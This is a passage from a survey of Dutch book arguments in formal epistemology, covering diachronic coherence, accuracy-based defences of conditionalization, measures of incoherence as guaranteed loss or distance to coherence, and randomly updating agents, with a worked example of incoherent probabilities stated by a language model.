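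Darrell Rowbottom responded that the couple are not blameless, because it would be irrational for a husband and wife to keep making bets that drain their joint account when they could easily talk first. Easwaran and Stern argue more generally that a group is under rational pressure to have coherent credences if its members share a goal and can coordinate. Suppose the couple are buying dinner. If he expects rain and buys a roast to eat by the fire, while she expects sunshine and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic, they waste money on one of the meals. A politician and a billionaire who supports his party may also share a goal, but if the law forbids them to coordinate, they are not irrational when their actions clash.

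By this standard, a person usually owes consistency to her earlier self, because she has kept most of her goals and can remember what she thought. One exception Easwaran and Stern mention is Saul, whose values changed so drastically on the road to Damascus that he might regard his earlier self as a competitor. Another is people who cannot remember what they learned the night before. The spaghetti eater seems to be one of these, since he later has no access to what he knew at dinner. By contrast, the football agent remembers Friday and wants the same money on both days.

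Their condition supports less than a full rule of conditionalization, though. A couple can become coherent by settling on any shared credence. On Friday, the football agent can likewise remove the conflict either by planning to move to 0.6 or by lowering to 0.5 her credence in a win given a fit striker. Both repairs satisfy the demand for coherence equally well.

Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, also treats the couple and the single person alike, but reaches a more severe conclusion. The title refers to a computer science problem in which processors must agree on a value although some of them may be faulty and send different values to different recipients. Miller argues that Dutch books at one time, diachronic Dutch books and disagreements between peers all arise from uncorrected faults of this kind. An ideally rational agent would have none of them,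 but Miller does not think humans should be held to that standard. On this analysis, the wife's higher credence in rain is like a hardware fault. That seems to beg the question against Christensen, whose point was that people can differ about the weather without either having made a mistake.

Van Fraassen based the duty of consistency on commitment. He thought of expressing a credence as something like making a promise, so a person who does not stand behind her own future credences lacks integrity. Maher accepts that a credence is a commitment, but only to choose in certain ways now. Someone therefore breaks no promise by revising it tomorrow, or by thinking today that a commitment she might make tomorrow would be foolish.

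Defenders of time-slice rationality reject the duty altogether. Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), hold that what a person can rationally believe at a given time depends only on her state at that time. Her past credences matter only as possible evidence, just as another person's might. On this view, conditionalization cannot be a basic requirement, because it makes Saturday's credences depend on Friday's. The requirement is instead to believe at each moment what one's present evidence supports. The man who has forgotten his dinner is then right to have a credence of 0.10 that he ate spaghetti, since that is what his remaining evidence supports.

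The time-slice view has a drawback if the same evidence can support more than one credence. Suppose any credence between 0.5 and 0.7 in a home win is reasonable. On that view, a person could then have a credence of 0.5 one day and 0.7 the next, having learned nothing, and be rational on both days. Hedden favours the view that a body of evidence supports only one set of credences, which would rule this out, but many philosophers find this too strict.

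### Plans and changes of mind

The football agent's rule can be at fault even if nobody owes anything to an earlier self, because she has the rule and the conflicting conditional credence at the same time. The comparison with the couple does not excuse her, because Christensen has not planned his wife's opinion about rain and cannot choose it for her. A closer comparison would be a husband who thinks the chance of rain is 0.25 but tells his wife to bet their joint money as if it were 0.5, so that by his own credences they can expect to lose money.

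Suppose an agent sincerely plans to move her credence in a home win to 0.6 if she learns that the striker is fit, but when she learns this on Saturday she moves to 0.5 instead. A bookmaker who knows only her plan cannot exploit this change of mind. Colin Howson tried to show by logic alone that such a change is irrational. In his argument, which Maher discusses, a conditional credence of 0.6 means that the agent accepts the statement "if I learn that the striker is fit and nothing else, the fair price for a home win will be 0.60". When she learns only that he is fit, she should therefore conclude that the fair price is 0.60. Maher replies that someone who learns the first half of a conditional can give up the conditional instead of accepting the second half. It would be inconsistent to keep the conditional and reject its conclusion, but the agent has given up the conditional, since her conditional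 credence is now also 0.5.

She may have changed her mind for a good reason, like the physicist who recognised the digits of π, or on a whim. Her credences and the available bets could be the same in both cases, so a betting argument cannot distinguish them. To condemn the whim, a critic has to appeal to reasons.

### A certainty that no bookmaker can exploit

Someone can also have terrible beliefs without being exposed to a sure loss. A supporter is certain that her team will win today. She conditionalizes on whatever she learns and gives positive credence to every possible half-time score, so when the team is losing 0–3 at half-time, she is still certain that it will win.

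She has applied the rule correctly. Because her credence in a win was 1, her credence in "0–3 at half-time and no win" was 0. Her credence in "0–3 at half-time and a win" was therefore equal to her credence in "0–3 at half-time", and dividing the first by the second gives her a credence of 1 in a win given that score. The same calculation applies to any evidence to which she gave a positive credence, so no such evidence can lower her credence in a win.

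By the converse theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. At half-time she would pay 0.99 for a ticket that returns 1 if her team wins. If the team loses, as it almost certainly will, she loses 0.99, about twenty times what the football agent loses on bets with the same main stake. But she would gain 0.01 if the team came back to win, so her credences alone do not guarantee the bookmaker's profit. He is relying on his knowledge of football. The theorem stops applying to her only when she learns something to which she gave credence 0, such as the final score after a defeat, because conditionalization then does not specify her new credences.

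An agent can even avoid exposure to a sure loss by making her beliefs worse. Maher raised the case of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. His present credence that it is safe, given that he hears the song, is close to 0, so the change he foresees would violate conditionalization. He could avoid the violation by raising that conditional credence to 1 now, while he is still thinking clearly. Skyrms denies that anything in Lewis's argument recommends this. He also points out that Ulysses would then need to justify today's change instead of the later one.

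### Accuracy instead of money

If a sure loss is only a symptom, it should be possible to describe the fault without mentioning bets. Two arguments try to do this by measuring how far credences are from the truth. A common measure is squared error, which gives a credence of r in a proposition a score of (1 − r)² if the proposition is true and r² if it is false. Lower scores are better.

In *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), Hilary Greaves and David Wallace prove that a person who wants to be accurate should expect conditionalization to serve her best. Let c be the football agent's Friday credence in a home win given that the striker is fit, and r the credence she plans to have if he is. By her own Friday credences, her expected squared error in that case is

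c × (1 − r)² + (1 − c) × r² = c × (1 − c) + (r − c)².

The first term on the right does not depend on her plan, and the second is zero only if r = c. With c = 0.6, her plan to move to 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for conditionalization. She has credence 0.5 that the striker is fit, so her plan increases her expected error by 0.005 overall. This comes close to identifying the fault directly, which is that she has adopted one plan when another is better by her own Friday credences.

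The proof depends on a measure of accuracy, such as squared error, by which any agent with coherent credences expects her own credences to do best. Other measures lack this property. If error were the distance from the truth, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a win would expect an error of 0.48 from that credence but only 0.40 from a credence of 1. She would then expect to be more accurate if she planned to become certain of a win. The proof relies on the choice of measure much as the betting argument relies on the assumption that credences are fair prices.

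Easwaran and Stern call the norm that Greaves and Wallace support "pseudo-diachronic", because it requires a person only to *plan* to conditionalize. Her plan is evaluated by the credences she has when she makes it. A defender of time slices can therefore accept the result, and an unplanned change of mind on Saturday does not violate the norm.

*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2020), by R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, measures an agent's total inaccuracy by adding the inaccuracy of her earlier credences to that of her later ones. If her plan departs from conditionalization, some alternative set of initial credences, with its own plan, has lower total inaccuracy in every possible outcome. A coherent agent who plans to conditionalize has no such alternative. The argument does not rely on the agent's expectations.

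In the striker example, the agent's Friday credences are 0.3 in "fit and a win", 0.2 in "fit and no win" and 0.5 in "not fit", and she plans to divide her credence equally between the first two if the striker is fit. A second agent has Friday credences of 4/15, 7/30 and ½, and plans to move to 8/15 in a win if he is fit, as conditionalization requires. The table adds up the squared errors for these three possibilities over both days.

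| | Fit, home win | Fit, no home win | Not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football agent | 1.280 | 1.480 | 0.380 |
| Alternative | 1.278 | 1.478 | 0.376 |

The alternative is slightly more accurate in every outcome. Like the sure loss, this does not show which part of the combination is wrong. The alternative has both different Friday credences and a different plan from the agent's.

The example of Christensen and his wife is also a problem for arguments that add up errors across time. Easwaran and Stern argue that whatever makes a person care about her total accuracy over several days could also make a group care about its members' total accuracy. If Christensen and his wife both moved to a credence of 0.375 in rain, their combined squared error would fall from 0.8125 to about 0.781 if it rains, and from 0.3125 to about 0.281 if it does not. Anyone who concludes that the football agent should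 change her beliefs because this would lower her total error must explain why the couple need not change theirs. Greaves and Wallace avoid this difficulty because they never add one day's accuracy to another's.

Neither argument counts against the supporter whose team is losing 0–3. By her own credences, the expected error of staying certain of a win is zero, so she cannot expect any other plan to do better. Nor is any alternative more accurate in every outcome, because if the team comes back to win, her credence of 1 will be perfectly accurate. If it loses, her squared error will be 1, the largest possible for a single proposition, but we can learn that only from the final score.

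## Measuring incoherence by the size of the guaranteed loss

Someone whose credence is 0.6 that the home team will win and 0.41 that it will not is incoherent, and so is someone with a credence of 0.9 in each. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either of them, but the second person's credences are much further from coherent. The guaranteed loss seems a natural way to express this difference, provided we divide it by some measure of how much each person bets, because doubling every stake doubles the loss without changing anyone's credences.

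### What to divide by

In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane begin with the size of a single bet. Suppose an agent pays 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the home team wins. The stake is 1, the most she can lose is 0.60, and the most the bookmaker can lose is 0.40. They call the last two escrows, because each party might have to deposit that much to show they can pay. Their earlier *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) used only the escrows.

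To get the divisor for a series of bets, one can add up their sizes or take the largest. Schervish and colleagues set conditions on any way of combining the sizes, for example that the order of the bets makes no difference and that a bigger bet never reduces the result. Among the methods that meet these conditions, adding gives the largest divisor and taking the maximum gives the smallest. An agent's score is the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to divisor over all choices of bets.

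The choice of divisor can change which of two people counts as more incoherent. Ann has credence 0.6 in a home win, 0.6 in a draw and 0 in an away win. Beth has credence 0.42 in each. A bookmaker sells them tickets with a stake of 1 each. Ann buys tickets on a home win and a draw for a total of 1.20 and gets back at most 1, so she loses at least 0.20. Beth buys all three tickets for 1.26 and gets back exactly 1, so she loses 0.26. No other choice of bets would give a higher ratio of guaranteed loss to divisor for either of them.

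| Guaranteed loss divided by | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Total stake | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| Largest stake | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| Agent's total escrow | 0.167 | 0.206 |
| Bookmaker's total escrow | 0.250 | 0.149 |

Ann is more incoherent on two of these measures and Beth on the other two. Beth's total loss is larger, but the bookmaker needs three bets to cause it.

The escrows have an obvious meaning for bettors, and Schervish and colleagues had not found a comparable one for the stake. But the escrows give odd results for certainties. Suppose someone buys a ticket on a contradiction, which can never win. She is sure to lose her whole escrow, so dividing by her escrow gives a score of 1 whether she pays 0.01 or 0.50. The bookmaker cannot lose, so his escrow is zero and dividing by it gives no finite score. Dividing by the stake gives scores of 0.01 and 0.50, as one would expect.

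Schervish and colleagues applied their method to a common statistical practice. A statistician must decide whether a mean is 0 or 1, and always accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting 0. If both mistakes are equally bad and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, this policy is best for someone with a prior credence of 0.7586 that the mean is 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone with a prior credence of 0.6676. The instrument's precision is not evidence about the mean, so a statistician who follows the policy in both cases is incoherent. The incoherence score, relative to the statistician's total escrow, is about 0.083.

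### A linear program

The best book sometimes leaves out bets on some of the propositions. In another of their examples, an agent has credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 in three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A bookmaker who sells her all three tickets gains 0.60 on a total stake of 3, or 0.20 per unit. If he leaves out the first ticket, he gains at least 0.50 on a total stake of 2, or 0.25 per unit.

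A computer can find the best stakes for any list of propositions. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the agent's credences and b₁, …, bₙ the bookmaker's stakes, positive where he buys from her and negative where he sells. Let Iᵢ be 1 in the outcomes where proposition i is true and 0 in the others. The bookmaker's problem is to

maximize t

subject to b₁ × (I₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ × (Iₙ − pₙ) ≥ t in every possible outcome,

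and |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

If we write each stake as a purchase minus a sale, the absolute values disappear and this becomes a linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are all linear. Standard software can solve it, although the list of outcomes may be impractically long. The maximum t is the largest profit the bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake, and it is zero exactly when the agent is coherent.

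### Profit as distance

The same number can be defined without betting, as the smallest d for which the agent could become coherent by changing each of her credences by at most d. De Bona and Finger proved this in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2014), a technical report that preceded their article *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2015). Their proof connected research by computer scientists, who had measured how far a collection of probabilities was from consistency, with separate research by philosophers and statisticians, who had measured how much money an agent with those probabilities could lose.

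One half of the proof puts an upper limit on the guaranteed profit. Let μ be any coherent set of credences that differs from the agent's by at most d in every proposition. Under μ, the bookmaker's expected payoff from the bet on proposition i is bᵢ × (μᵢ − pᵢ), which is at most d times the size of the stake. Since the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1, his total expected payoff is at most d. His guaranteed profit cannot exceed his expected payoff, so it is also at most d.

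It remains to show that he can guarantee that much. Dragonevskiy does this by treating the problem as a game, in which the bookmaker chooses stakes and an opponent chooses a coherent μ to keep the bookmaker's expected payoff as low as possible. If the bookmaker moves first, the opponent can do no better than to pick the worst single outcome, so the value of the game is the guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the bookmaker puts his whole stake on the proposition where μ is furthest from the agent's credence. The opponent therefore picks the μ that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and the value of the game is the distance d. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in games of this kind, so

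guaranteed profit = the minimum over coherent μ of the largest |μᵢ − pᵢ|.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model stated the probability that a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations, would fall in each of three ranges. The third range combines the first two.

| Range of the return | Stated probability | Bookmaker's trade | Nearest coherent value |
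|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys a third of a ticket for 0.1333 | 0.4111 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys a third of a ticket for 0.1278 | 0.3944 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells a third of a ticket for 0.2722 | 0.8056 |

The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The bookmaker receives 0.0111 more for the ticket he sells than he pays for the tickets he buys. If he has to pay out on the ticket he sold, he collects the same amount on one of the tickets he bought. His total stake is 1, so his profit per unit is 0.0111. This is also the distance to coherence, because closing a gap of 0.0334 by changing three numbers requires changing at least one of them by at least a third of the gap.

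### The worst fault or all of them

Someone with credence 0.6 that it will rain in Oslo tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not has a score of 0.1 per unit of total stake. If she also has these credences about rain in Lima, her score is still 0.1, because the bookmaker makes the same profit per unit however he divides his stake between the two cities. A score divided by the total stake therefore measures only her worst incoherence.

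If the bookmaker may instead stake up to 1 on each proposition, the agent's guaranteed loss is 0.2 with Oslo alone and 0.4 with both cities. De Bona and Finger prove that this loss equals the smallest total change she could make to become coherent. They adapted the measure from one by the philosopher Julia Staffel, who allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. Under that restriction, some incoherent agents cannot be Dutch-booked.

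De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer to limit each stake because the score then reflects faults anywhere in a person's credences. But the score also grows with the length of the list. Someone who states the Oslo credences ten times in different words scores 2 instead of 0.2, while her guaranteed loss per unit of total stake remains 0.1. Loss per unit of total stake is therefore more useful for comparing lists of different lengths.

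### Scoring an updating rule

De Bona and Staffel extend the measure to plans for belief change. Skyrms pointed out that a planned price for H after learning E works like a price for a conditional bet, so a plan can go into the program as one more conditional credence. The football agent then has two conditional credences in a home win given that the striker is fit, 0.6 from her present opinion and 0.5 from her rule.

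For a planned credence r, the program measures the gap from a coherent μ as

μ(H and E) − r × μ(E).

The guaranteed loss is the difference between r and μ's conditional credence in H given E, multiplied by μ(E). If no stake may exceed 1, the football agent's score is 0.05, her loss from the three trades. The stakes in those trades were 1, 0.10 and 1, so her score per unit of total stake is 0.05 / 2.1, or about 0.024.

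Because the error is multiplied by μ(E), a large error after unlikely evidence adds little to the score, as with the football agent's loss. An agent in De Bona and Staffel's paper who also plans a credence 0.1 too low loses 0.08, because her credence in the evidence is 0.8. Someone with only 0.01 credence that the striker is fit could plan a credence 0.8 too low and lose 0.008.

This weighting is reasonable if the purpose is to evaluate the whole plan before any evidence arrives, because she will probably never use the bad entry in her rule. Greaves and Wallace use the same weighting in their accuracy argument, where they multiply the expected error after E by the present credence in E.

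The weighting also does not hide an error made after every possible piece of evidence. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in a home win and considers the attendance irrelevant to the result, but plans to move to 0.5 whatever the attendance is. She thinks a thousand attendance figures are equally likely. Each entry in her rule would lose her only 0.0001 by itself, but the bookmaker can sell her one ticket on Friday for 0.60 and buy it back on Saturday for 0.50, whatever the figure. With each stake limited to 1, she scores 0.10. Dividing by the total stake would give about 0.0001, because that total includes a thousand possible Saturday bets, only one of which will take place. The total stake is therefore a poor divisor for rules that cover many possible pieces of evidence.

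The weighting is misleading if we want to know how well someone will respond once the evidence has arrived. A night watchman who plans to ignore the fire alarm gets a very low incoherence score if he thinks it is unlikely to ring. He could lower his score by becoming more confident that it won't ring, without improving his response. When it rings, we should judge his response by the difference between the credence he has in a fire and the credence he ought to have.

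One could leave out the weighting and measure how much the conditional credences themselves must change. De Bona and Finger explain that the constraints are then no longer linear and that a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. They also report an objection by Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari that distances between conditional probabilities are merely geometrical. Unlikely evidence would still get special treatment, because the logic De Bona and Finger use accepts any conditional probability if the condition has probability zero. An agent with credence 0.01 in E could therefore become consistent by lowering it to 0, so if her only fault concerned E, her total distance from consistency could never exceed 0.01. It seems better to keep the weighted score as a measure of the plan and report the unweighted error separately.

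### Learning something when one is already incoherent

Conditionalization provides no guidance for people who start with incoherent credences. De Bona and Staffel describe Jane and Clara, who have the same credences. In terms of the football match, these are 0.4 in "fit and a win", 0.4 in "fit and no win", 0.9 in "fit" and 0.1 in "not fit". If they learn that the striker is fit, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in a win and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both would then be coherent, but Jane's plan seems to fit her present opinions better, since both women now have equal credence in "fit and a win" and "fit and no win".

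A Dutch book exists against both women whatever they plan, so the yes-or-no test cannot explain this difference. De Bona and Staffel measure how much each plan adds to the sure loss, with each stake limited to 1. Without any plan, both women would lose 0.10, because their credence in "fit" is 0.1 higher than their combined credence in the two cases that make it up. Jane's plan adds nothing, while Clara's raises the loss to 0.23. De Bona and Staffel call a plan that adds nothing "tolerant conditionalization", which for coherent agents is the same as ordinary conditionalization.

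Other plans besides Jane's also qualify. The smallest change that makes the initial credences coherent is to keep 0.9 in "fit" and divide the missing 0.1 between the two cases in any proportion. The credence in "fit and a win" would then be between 0.4 and 0.5, and dividing by 0.9 gives a conditional credence in a win between 4/9 and 5/9. Any plan in this range adds nothing to the guaranteed loss.

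An incoherent person can increase her guaranteed loss by planning to follow her own conditional credences. If Clara also has a credence of 0.3 in a win *given* that the striker is fit, her guaranteed loss is 0.23 before we consider any plan. Planning to move to 0.3 raises the loss to 0.36, while planning to move to 4/9 adds nothing. Following the ratio formula can also increase the loss. Suppose her credence in "not fit" is 0.2 and the other three are unchanged. The ratio formula still gives 0.4 / 0.9, or 4/9, but the smallest repair is now to lower "fit" to 0.8, and only a plan to move to 0.5 avoids extra loss.

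The advice also depends on the divisor. Suppose a person's credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities add up to more than 1. If we measure her loss against her total escrow, the recommended plan is to scale all her credences down by the same factor and then conditionalize. De Bona and Staffel accept that people may choose other divisors for particular purposes.

They regard tolerant conditionalization as a cautious policy for people who don't know where their incoherence comes from, not as a requirement of rationality. If Clara discovers that her 0.4 for "fit and no win" came from an arithmetic error, she should correct that number, even if her new plan then increases the loss measured from her old credences.

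### The choice of propositions

In the stock example, the first two probabilities are coherent by themselves, so a bookmaker who had asked for only those two could not have guaranteed a profit. Adding the third probability raised the score from 0 to 0.011. As Andrews and Sarkar note, adding a proposition can raise the score but never lower it, because the bookmaker can place no bet on the new proposition and still make any book that was available before. A low score may therefore mean only that the bookmaker asked about few propositions, or about propositions with few logical connections between them.

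A longer list does not have to produce a higher score. Staffel showed that, when each stake is limited to 1, a person can always give a new proposition a credence that adds nothing to her loss. To do this, the person takes one of the coherent sets of credences nearest to her own and uses its value for the new proposition. In the stock example, the only such value for the third range is 0.7833. This works even for people who are already incoherent, so they can form new opinions without first repairing all the old ones.

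### Why a lower score might be better

The score does not measure accuracy. The supporter who is still certain of a win at 0–3 down can score zero, while someone whose sensible probabilities for the three possible results add up to 1.02 gets a worse score.

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel argues that people who cannot be fully coherent have reason to come closer to it. De Bona and Staffel cite psychological evidence that people neglect base rates and judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. If only perfect coherence had any value, such people would gain nothing by making their errors smaller. Staffel answers that any incoherent credences can be brought closer to coherence, on some way of measuring the distance, by a series of steps that make them more accurate in every possible world and also reduce the sure loss. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability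 & guidance value*, argues that this strategy needs a small change.

The person with the Oslo credences can take such steps by lowering both from 0.6 to 0.55 and then to 0.5. With each stake limited to 1, her sure loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to zero. Her total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.505 and then to 0.5, whether or not it rains. She could also become coherent by keeping 0.6 for rain and lowering the other credence to 0.4. That also removes the sure loss, but her total squared error rises from 0.52 to 0.72 if it stays dry.

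## Agents whose updates are partly random

Every updating rule in the examples so far assigned one new credence to each piece of evidence. If the striker is fit, for example, the football agent always moves to 0.5. A stochastic updater adopts one of several possible credences at random in response to the same evidence. People whose judgement depends on their mood may update this way, and so may language models, which can give different probabilities when someone repeats a question.

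Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, points out that the standard arguments for conditionalization assume that nobody updates partly at random. He calls this assumption Deterministic Updating and finds it unmotivated. Subjective Bayesians allow people to start with almost any coherent credences, so they need a reason for insisting that each piece of evidence has only one permissible response. The arguments for conditionalization cannot supply that reason if they assume there is only one such response.

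### A forecaster with two answers

Pettigrew's example is a meteorologist called Condi. A hurricane has just hit Panama City, Pensacola, Mobile or Biloxi, and a friend is about to tell her whether it hit Florida, where only the first two are. Her updating rule allows two ways to update on each answer.

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
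| "Florida", one response | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| "Florida", other response | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| "Not Florida", one response | 0 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| "Not Florida", other response | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% |

Conditionalization would take her to 75% and 25% in either case, which her rule never does. Yet a bookmaker who bets with her on the four towns cannot guarantee her a loss. Pettigrew proves that a rule is safe from such a bookmaker if every possible response leaves the agent certain of the evidence that prompted it, and her earlier credences are a weighted average of all the possible responses, with positive weights. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 work for Condi. The calculation for Panama City, for example, is 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 60.

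If Condi always moved to 70% and 30%, the bookmaker could use Lewis's bets. As it is, he does not know beforehand whether her price for Panama City will be too low or too high.

The proof treats her random response as if it were further evidence. It constructs a probability function over both the towns and the responses, on which conditionalizing on a response produces exactly that response. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, traces this technique to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. He proves that a change from one set of credences to one of several others can be represented as conditionalizing exactly when the original set is a weighted average of the others. The agent may have no words for the proposition on which she supposedly conditionalizes.

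This condition places almost no limit on any single change of mind. Suppose Condi hears "Florida" and becomes 99% confident of Pensacola. A safe rule can allow this response one time in eight if she otherwise becomes about 86% confident of Panama City. Pettigrew shows that almost any response belongs to some safe rule, provided the agent becomes certain of the evidence. She must also give no credence to anything she had already ruled out, a requirement that Huttegger's version makes explicit. Vovk reached much the same result by supposing that the agent had made an extra observation.

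### Betting on the draw

A bookmaker who can also bet on Condi's random response has more power over her. The simplest case involves no news. On Friday the football agent has credence 0.6 in a home win (H). She will learn nothing overnight, but on Saturday her credence will be 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability. She knows that the draw is independent of the match. The average of 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.6, so she satisfies the martingale property.

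Because the draw is irrelevant to the match, her Friday credence in H is 0.6 given either result of the draw. The bookmaker therefore sells her a bet on H for 0.60 that stands only if she draws 0.5. He also buys a bet on H from her for 0.60 that stands only if she draws 0.7. On Saturday, he buys back the first bet for 0.50 if she drew 0.5, or sells back the second for 0.70 if she drew 0.7.

| | Draws 0.5, home win | Draws 0.5, no home win | Draws 0.7, home win | Draws 0.7, no home win |
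|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday: bet on H if she draws 0.5, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday: bet on H if she draws 0.7, sold for 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Saturday: bet on H at her new price | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She loses 0.10 in every outcome. Condi loses on the same trades if she thinks her random response is irrelevant to where the hurricane hit. Her credence in Panama City given "Florida" is then 0.75 whichever response she draws. She will trade at 0.70 or 0.80, so she loses 0.05. If the answer is "not Florida", she loses 0.05 on the corresponding bets on Mobile.

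Now suppose the football agent's draw does carry information. Perhaps she picks up hints about the team's form without being able to say what they are, and a home win is 50% likely when she draws 0.5 and 70% likely when she draws 0.7. If she knows this, her Friday prices for the two conditional bets are 0.50 and 0.70. Those are also her Saturday prices, so the bookmaker gains nothing by reversing the bets. No other Dutch book will work either, by Skyrms's converse theorem, because her Saturday credence is the one she would reach by conditionalizing on the draw.

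The two versions of the agent differ only in how their Friday credences connect the draw with the match.

| Friday credence in | Draws 0.5, home win | Draws 0.5, no home win | Draws 0.7, home win | Draws 0.7, no home win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw irrelevant | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Draw informative | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Both agents have credence 0.6 in a home win, expect each draw with credence 0.5, and will end up at 0.5 or 0.7. These numbers are not enough to tell which of them a bookmaker can exploit, so the martingale property does not guarantee safety. It averages over the draws, which lets an error of 0.1 in one direction cancel an error of 0.1 in the other. Reflection rules this out because it requires an agent's credence in a home win, given each draw, to equal the credence she adopts after that draw.

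The property is still necessary. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that she will draw 0.7 and credence 0.1 that she will draw 0.5, for an average of 0.68. The bookmaker buys a plain bet on H from her for 0.60 on Friday and sells it back at her Saturday price. She loses 0.10 if she draws 0.7 and gains 0.10 if she draws 0.5. He adds a side bet that pays her 0.02 if she draws 0.7 and costs her 0.18 if she draws 0.5, which is fair by her credences. She now loses 0.08 either way, which is the difference between the average of 0.68 and the Friday price of 0.60.

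With several propositions, the same weights must work for all of them. Suppose her credences on Friday are 0.40 in a home win, 0.35 in an away win and 0.25 in a tie, and on Saturday will become either 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Each Friday credence lies between its two possible Saturday values, so checking one proposition at a time would reveal nothing wrong. But on Saturday she will certainly give an away win and a tie the same price. If the bookmaker sells her a ticket on an away win for 0.35, buys one on a tie from her for 0.25, and reverses both trades on Saturday, she loses 0.10. Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2023) extends Dutch book arguments of this general kind to many forms of updating besides conditionalization.

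Huttegger considers the averaging condition necessary for rational learning. He also acknowledges that a legitimate change of belief is hard to distinguish from a capricious one when nobody can say what the agent has learned.

### Which arguments still favour conditionalization

Pettigrew distinguishes three forms of the norm, which concern the updates a person plans, those she is disposed to make and those she actually makes. If random rules are allowed, the Dutch book argument shows only that a person's rule should satisfy the averaging condition, which does not establish any of the three.

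Arguments that compare rules by their expected accuracy, or by how well the resulting credences guide later decisions, can do better. The result depends on how one scores a rule that might produce different credences in the same situation. If the rule's score is the average of the scores of its possible responses, a person always expects conditionalizing to do at least as well as any random rule, and strictly better if the measure is accuracy. This supports conditionalizing as a norm for plans and dispositions. With further premises, such as that people must make such plans and keep to them, it also supports the norm for actual updates. Briggs and Pettigrew's argument, which adds up inaccuracy over both times, also works if it uses average scores.

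The other method counts the draw as part of the situation. It permits a rule if the rule does best under *some* way of extending the person's credences to cover the draw. Condi's rule is permitted because we can always suppose that her draws are informative in the right way. Pettigrew finds averaging reasonable but knows of no argument that it is required, so he leaves open whether random rules are permissible.

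Choosing a favorable extension for an agent makes sense when she has no opinion about her own draws. The football agent has an opinion, so we can't choose her extension. If she stays at 0.6, her expected squared error on Saturday is 0.24. Moving randomly raises this to 0.25 if she thinks the draw is irrelevant, while moves of the same size lower it to 0.23 if she thinks the draw is informative in the way described above.

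### Sure losses, almost sure losses and expected losses

The guaranteed loss of 0.10 requires bets about the agent's own future credence, and Rescorla's objection to van Fraassen's book applies to those bets. On Saturday the bookmaker could trade without knowing her credence by offering both to buy a bet on H for 0.50 and to sell one for 0.70, and letting her choose. But nobody can settle Friday's conditional bets without establishing which credence she drew.

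A patient bookmaker can exploit the agent without betting on the draw. Suppose she makes a fresh, irrelevant draw each time he asks for her price. He buys a ticket on a home win from her if she says 0.50, or sells her one if she says 0.70. He then keeps asking until she gives the other price, and reverses the trade at that price, so she loses 0.20. He does not need to know how her credences work, and the chance that he is still waiting after eleven questions is 1 in 1,024.

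If the number of questions is unlimited, she loses with probability one. This is still weaker than a sure loss, because she could give the same price forever. It is weaker still in practice, because the match will begin at some point and the bookmaker may be left with an open bet.

The bookie's method is much riskier against an agent whose prices change in response to real information. Suppose he buys a ticket from her for 0.50 and waits for her price to reach 0.70. By her credences, the chance that it ever does is at most 0.50/0.70, or 5 in 7. If the chance were higher, the ticket would be worth more than 0.50, because its holder could plan to wait and sell at 0.70.

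A bookmaker who can ask the agent only one question can still make money on average. He buys a ticket from her for 0.50 if she says 0.50, and sells her one for 0.70 if she says 0.70.

| Agent's payoff | Home win | No home win |
|---|---|---|
| Draws 0.5 and sells for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Draws 0.7 and buys for 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Average over the two draws | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Her average payoff is −0.10 whether or not the home team wins, though she may well finish ahead on a particular Saturday. The bookmaker doesn't need an opinion about the match, as long as the draws are equally likely and independent of it.

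In *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, Catonini and Lanzani develop this difference into a general theory. Their agent receives signals about the state of the world and bets only on that state. In a "deterministic" Dutch book, the agent never gains, whatever the state and the signals, and loses in at least one case. They also define a weaker kind of book, in which the agent's average payoff, calculated from the real probabilities of the signals, is never positive in any state and is negative in at least one.

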